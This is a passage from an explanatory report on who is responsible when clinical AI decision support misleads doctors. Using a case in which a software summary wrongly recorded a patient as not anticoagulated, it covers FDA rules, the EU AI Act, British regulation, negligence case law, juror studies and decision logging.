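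### A 2004 paper on time pressure

The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The one source it cites is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, mainly in settings such as air traffic control and military command. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a later paper by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, describes an experiment with people planning missile strikes. In that experiment, the idea that time pressure increases reliance on automation was still a hypothesis to test.

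The pathologists described earlier relied only slightly more on AI under a countdown. But the FDA's rule does not depend on a large effect, because a doctor who has three minutes and no access to the pharmacy record cannot review the basis of the advice, even if hurrying does not change how much she trusts the software.

### What device status guarantees

If software counts as a medical device, the FDA can require a review before sale, quality controls during development and reports of serious incidents. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company often doesn't have to run a trial to test whether patients do better with the device, which helps explain why so few cleared AI devices have evidence that they do.

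Classifying software as a medical device does not guarantee that a hospital's laboratory connection works or that its doctors will notice an error. It also does not settle who pays for an injury. The US Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against manufacturers. Clearance through the 510(k) procedure generally does not block them. Patients can also sue over software that is not a device, and the guidance is not legally binding.

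### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation because a clinician is able to check its advice, but in the EU, a clinician's involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that every high-risk system must have human oversight.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a check. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority to reject the advice but give her only three minutes to check it, though a lawyer might argue that "support" includes time.

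Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this list. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. Appointment systems, patient identification systems and transcription tools for emergency calls are outside the triage category.

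The other route into the high-risk category is Annex I, which covers medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing says this means roughly Class IIa and above, on a scale from Class I (lowest risk) to Class III.

The two routes have different start dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both.

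| System | Route | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage software that is not a medical device | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis alert that is a device needing independent assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency triage software that is also such a device | Annex I, and perhaps Annex III too | Unsettled |

The third row is unsettled because the draft can be read two ways. Osborne Clarke thinks both routes apply at once, in which case the earlier date, December 2027, should bind the developer. But Eglovitch quotes a passage stating that triage systems that meet the conditions for devices "will be classified as high-risk pursuant to that provision and Annex I", which could mean the date is August 2028. A cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

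The final guidelines may not settle this either. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they will not be binding and that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Device law and the AI Act also have overlapping requirements. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would lower the risk class of some software. If a product no longer needed independent assessment as a result, it could fall outside the Annex I route.

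Hospitals may also keep using older systems for years without these protections. The high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An AI summary that a private hospital installs in 2027 might never have to meet the high-risk requirements if its design doesn't change significantly.

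The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. The original Act required organisations that use AI to ensure their staff understood it, but they must now only take measures to support that understanding.

### The British position

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These regulations are based on older EU rules and put much decision support software in the lowest class, whose manufacturers declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA also set up a national commission that year to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

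Two further NHS England standards cover the safety of health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce hazards, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that installs the software. The manufacturer and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. Both should log the risk that the pharmacy request fails and the summary does not show it, because the manufacturer can change the display and the hospital can repair the connection.

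Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes, a product that summarises with generative AI is likely to count as a medical device. That might also apply to the tool that produced the 79-year-old's summary. But if the tool were in the lowest device class, nobody outside the company would have to check the accuracy of its summaries before it was sold.

### What a reasonable clinician owes in an emergency

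Compliance with these rules does not determine whether a patient receives compensation. A patient who sues for negligence usually has to prove that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard and that this caused her injury.

Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor in England is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. American courts generally ask what a reasonably competent physician would have done in similar circumstances, though the wording varies by state.

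Urgency can excuse a doctor for not waiting for a test result that would take hours, but it is a poor excuse for skipping a question that takes ten seconds. A lawyer for the 79-year-old would therefore focus on why nobody asked the daughter what had replaced the warfarin. The doctor's lawyer would reply that all the information the team could see seemed consistent. Expert witnesses could reasonably disagree about whether a competent doctor would have asked.

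*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a British case from the 1980s, involved a similar problem with misleading information. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. He had asked a more senior doctor to check the catheter, but the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor was not negligent, because he had asked for help, but that the senior doctor was. One judge added that when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, courts should be slow to treat one mistake as negligence.

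A doctor who phones the on-call pharmacist before giving a clot-dissolving drug would be in a safer and legally stronger position. The pharmacist would take on some responsibility for the answer.

The baby's family still had to prove that the oxygen had caused his blindness. The House of Lords ordered a new trial on that point because there were several other possible causes. The 79-year-old would face the same difficulty if, for example, the scan suggested she was bleeding before she received the drug.

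### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A clinician can face a claim for following the software or for overruling it. In 2019, W. Nicholson Price II and two other legal scholars argued that the safest legal course was usually to provide standard care, whatever the AI advised. A doctor could be liable if following unusual advice harmed a patient, but probably not for rejecting unusual advice that was correct. This protects patients from strange recommendations but discourages doctors from using AI advice that improves on standard care. These legal risks could change if consulting AI becomes part of standard care.

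Experiments with the public suggest how American jurors might judge physicians who receive AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants considered physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI had advised unusual care, rejecting the advice gave physicians no similar protection.

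*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,334 people a case about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows roughly what share of participants sided with the patient.

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
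| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often it misses cases | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Rejecting correct AI advice made the radiologist look considerably worse than having no AI at all. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it gave the radiologist little or no protection, since the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The night team would be in much the same position as a radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, so the AI's mistake would probably do little to protect them.

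Telling participants about false alarms reduced blame for missing the brain bleed from 73% to 49%, though the effect in the cancer case was much smaller. A hospital that measures how often its alerts are wrong could therefore help a nurse explain why she ignored one.

These percentages do not predict verdicts. Each group had only about 130 people, so the margin of error is roughly eight points. Participants read a short summary and judged alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The radiologist had the whole image to examine, unlike an emergency doctor working from an incomplete record. In England, judges almost always decide negligence claims without a jury.

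If doctors expect to be blamed mainly for overruling AI, they may order an extra scan or treatment whenever it flags a possible problem. This could save a patient with a bleed, but false alarms would also lead to more unnecessary scans and treatments.

### Claims against hospitals and developers

A patient in England would normally sue the NHS trust, which is legally responsible for its employees' negligence and pays any compensation. The doctor does not pay, but the General Medical Council may still investigate her. In the United States, patients often sue the physician personally. Even if an insurer pays, it must report any malpractice payment made on her behalf to a national database, so an American doctor has more to lose from the same mistake.

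Hospitals can also be liable for how they organise care. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait four to five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage from a bleed. The UK Supreme Court held that the trust had a duty not to give him misleading information about waiting times and had breached it.

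A lawyer could argue by analogy that a hospital must take reasonable care over the information its software gives staff. The argument would be strongest if the hospital knew that pharmacy requests failed at night. If it did not know, the patient would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have tested the connection. Claims about the missing pharmacist would be harder to win, because courts are often reluctant to decide how a hospital should spend a limited budget.

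Few published judgments deal with modern AI advice at the bedside, so cases about older kinds of software are the best guide. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a woman suffered brain damage after surgery, and her family argued that the design of the hospital's ordering software prevented the continuous oxygen monitoring her surgeon wanted. A US federal appeals court revived the claim against the software company after a lower court had dismissed it. The ruling shows that a software company may still be liable for its design when a doctor placed the order, although it did not establish that this software was defective.

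A developer may reply that its instructions told clinicians to verify every summary. The FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions could help a patient answer this. A company that sells software for decisions that leave no time for review can hardly present the clinician's review as its main safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, draws a related lesson from aviation, where interface design contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It argues that developers and vendors must communicate clearly about their systems.

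European patients will soon find it easier to get compensation from developers. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume the defect. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, so national law still governs most claims based on fault.

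Britain also has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is unclear whether software delivered over the internet counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has taken on a review of this law.

### What a decision log has to contain

These claims are hard to judge if nobody can establish what was on the screen. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) is mainly about military systems, but her advice to consider accountability while designing the interface applies here too.

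| What to log | Entry for the 79-year-old | Question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs available, with times | "Pharmacy request sent 01:38, timed out 01:39" | Did the record exist but fail to arrive? |
| Advice exactly as shown | "Not anticoagulated", with the software version | Did the screen mention the gap? |
| When someone opened the advice | 01:52 | Did the doctor see it before she chose the treatment? |
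| Family report in the relative's words | "They stopped her warfarin" (daughter) | Who turned this into "no anticoagulant"? |
| Reason for the decision | "Asked about new tablets; daughter unsure" | What did the doctor check, and what did she know? |

Software can record the first three automatically. The last two take a clinician's time, so a hospital should ask for them only before decisions that are hard to undo, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug.

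Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason only when they reject the advice. This makes agreeing easier and leaves the hospital with no explanation when someone follows wrong advice. It would be fairer to ask clinicians "What did you check?" whether they accept or reject the advice.

Logs can also mislead an investigator. If a log shows that a doctor had the old letter open for four seconds, this may look damning to a lawyer who has spent two days reading the letter. A log entry can prove that a warning appeared on the screen, but not that anyone could act on it. The investigator also needs to know how many patients the doctor had and whether a pharmacist was available. Staff may write defensively if they expect managers to use the log against them.

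The AI Act requires hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that kept the logs for only six months could therefore delete evidence before the injured person brings a claim.

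### Whether responsibility follows control

The simplest test is to ask who could have prevented the error and whether the law gives that person or organisation a reason to do so.

| What could have prevented the error | Who had control | Legal pressure to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that does not turn a missing record into "Not anticoagulated" | Developer | Depends on whether the summary is a device and on product liability law |
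| A warning about the missing pharmacy record | Developer and hospital | Strong if the system is high-risk in the EU; otherwise patchy |
| Pharmacy access or a pharmacist at night | Hospital and those who fund it | Weak, because courts hesitate over budgets |
| Asking what replaced the warfarin | Treating clinician | Strong, through negligence law and professional discipline |

By this test, the clinician is partly responsible because she could have asked the daughter. She had no control over anything in the first three rows, but her duty is the clearest. A patient can question her conduct without knowing anything about software, whereas a claim against the developer may need technical experts and documents that the company holds. The moral crumple zone described earlier can therefore form even when the written rules divide responsibility sensibly.

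The new EU rules correct some of this by giving developers and hospitals their own duties, but those duties depend on how regulators classify the system. A simple summary tool could avoid high-risk classification under both routes and still mislead a doctor about a drug that determines the treatment. It would make more sense to classify such software by how clinicians can be expected to use it than by what its developer calls it.

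If a vendor's contract makes the hospital pay for injuries that the software causes, the vendor has less reason to fix a known fault. A hospital with enough bargaining power could insist that the vendor pay for injuries caused by faults in the software, while the hospital pays for those caused by faults in its own connections and staffing. Small hospitals may have to accept whatever contract the vendor offers.

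Perhaps nobody was negligent. Experts might accept the doctor's reasoning, the hospital might have tested the software properly, and the pharmacy connection might have failed for the first time that night. In England, the 79-year-old would probably receive nothing unless she could prove that the software was a defective product. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. Such a scheme would pay for her care, but someone would still have to find out why the software wrote "Not anticoagulated" and stop it from happening again.
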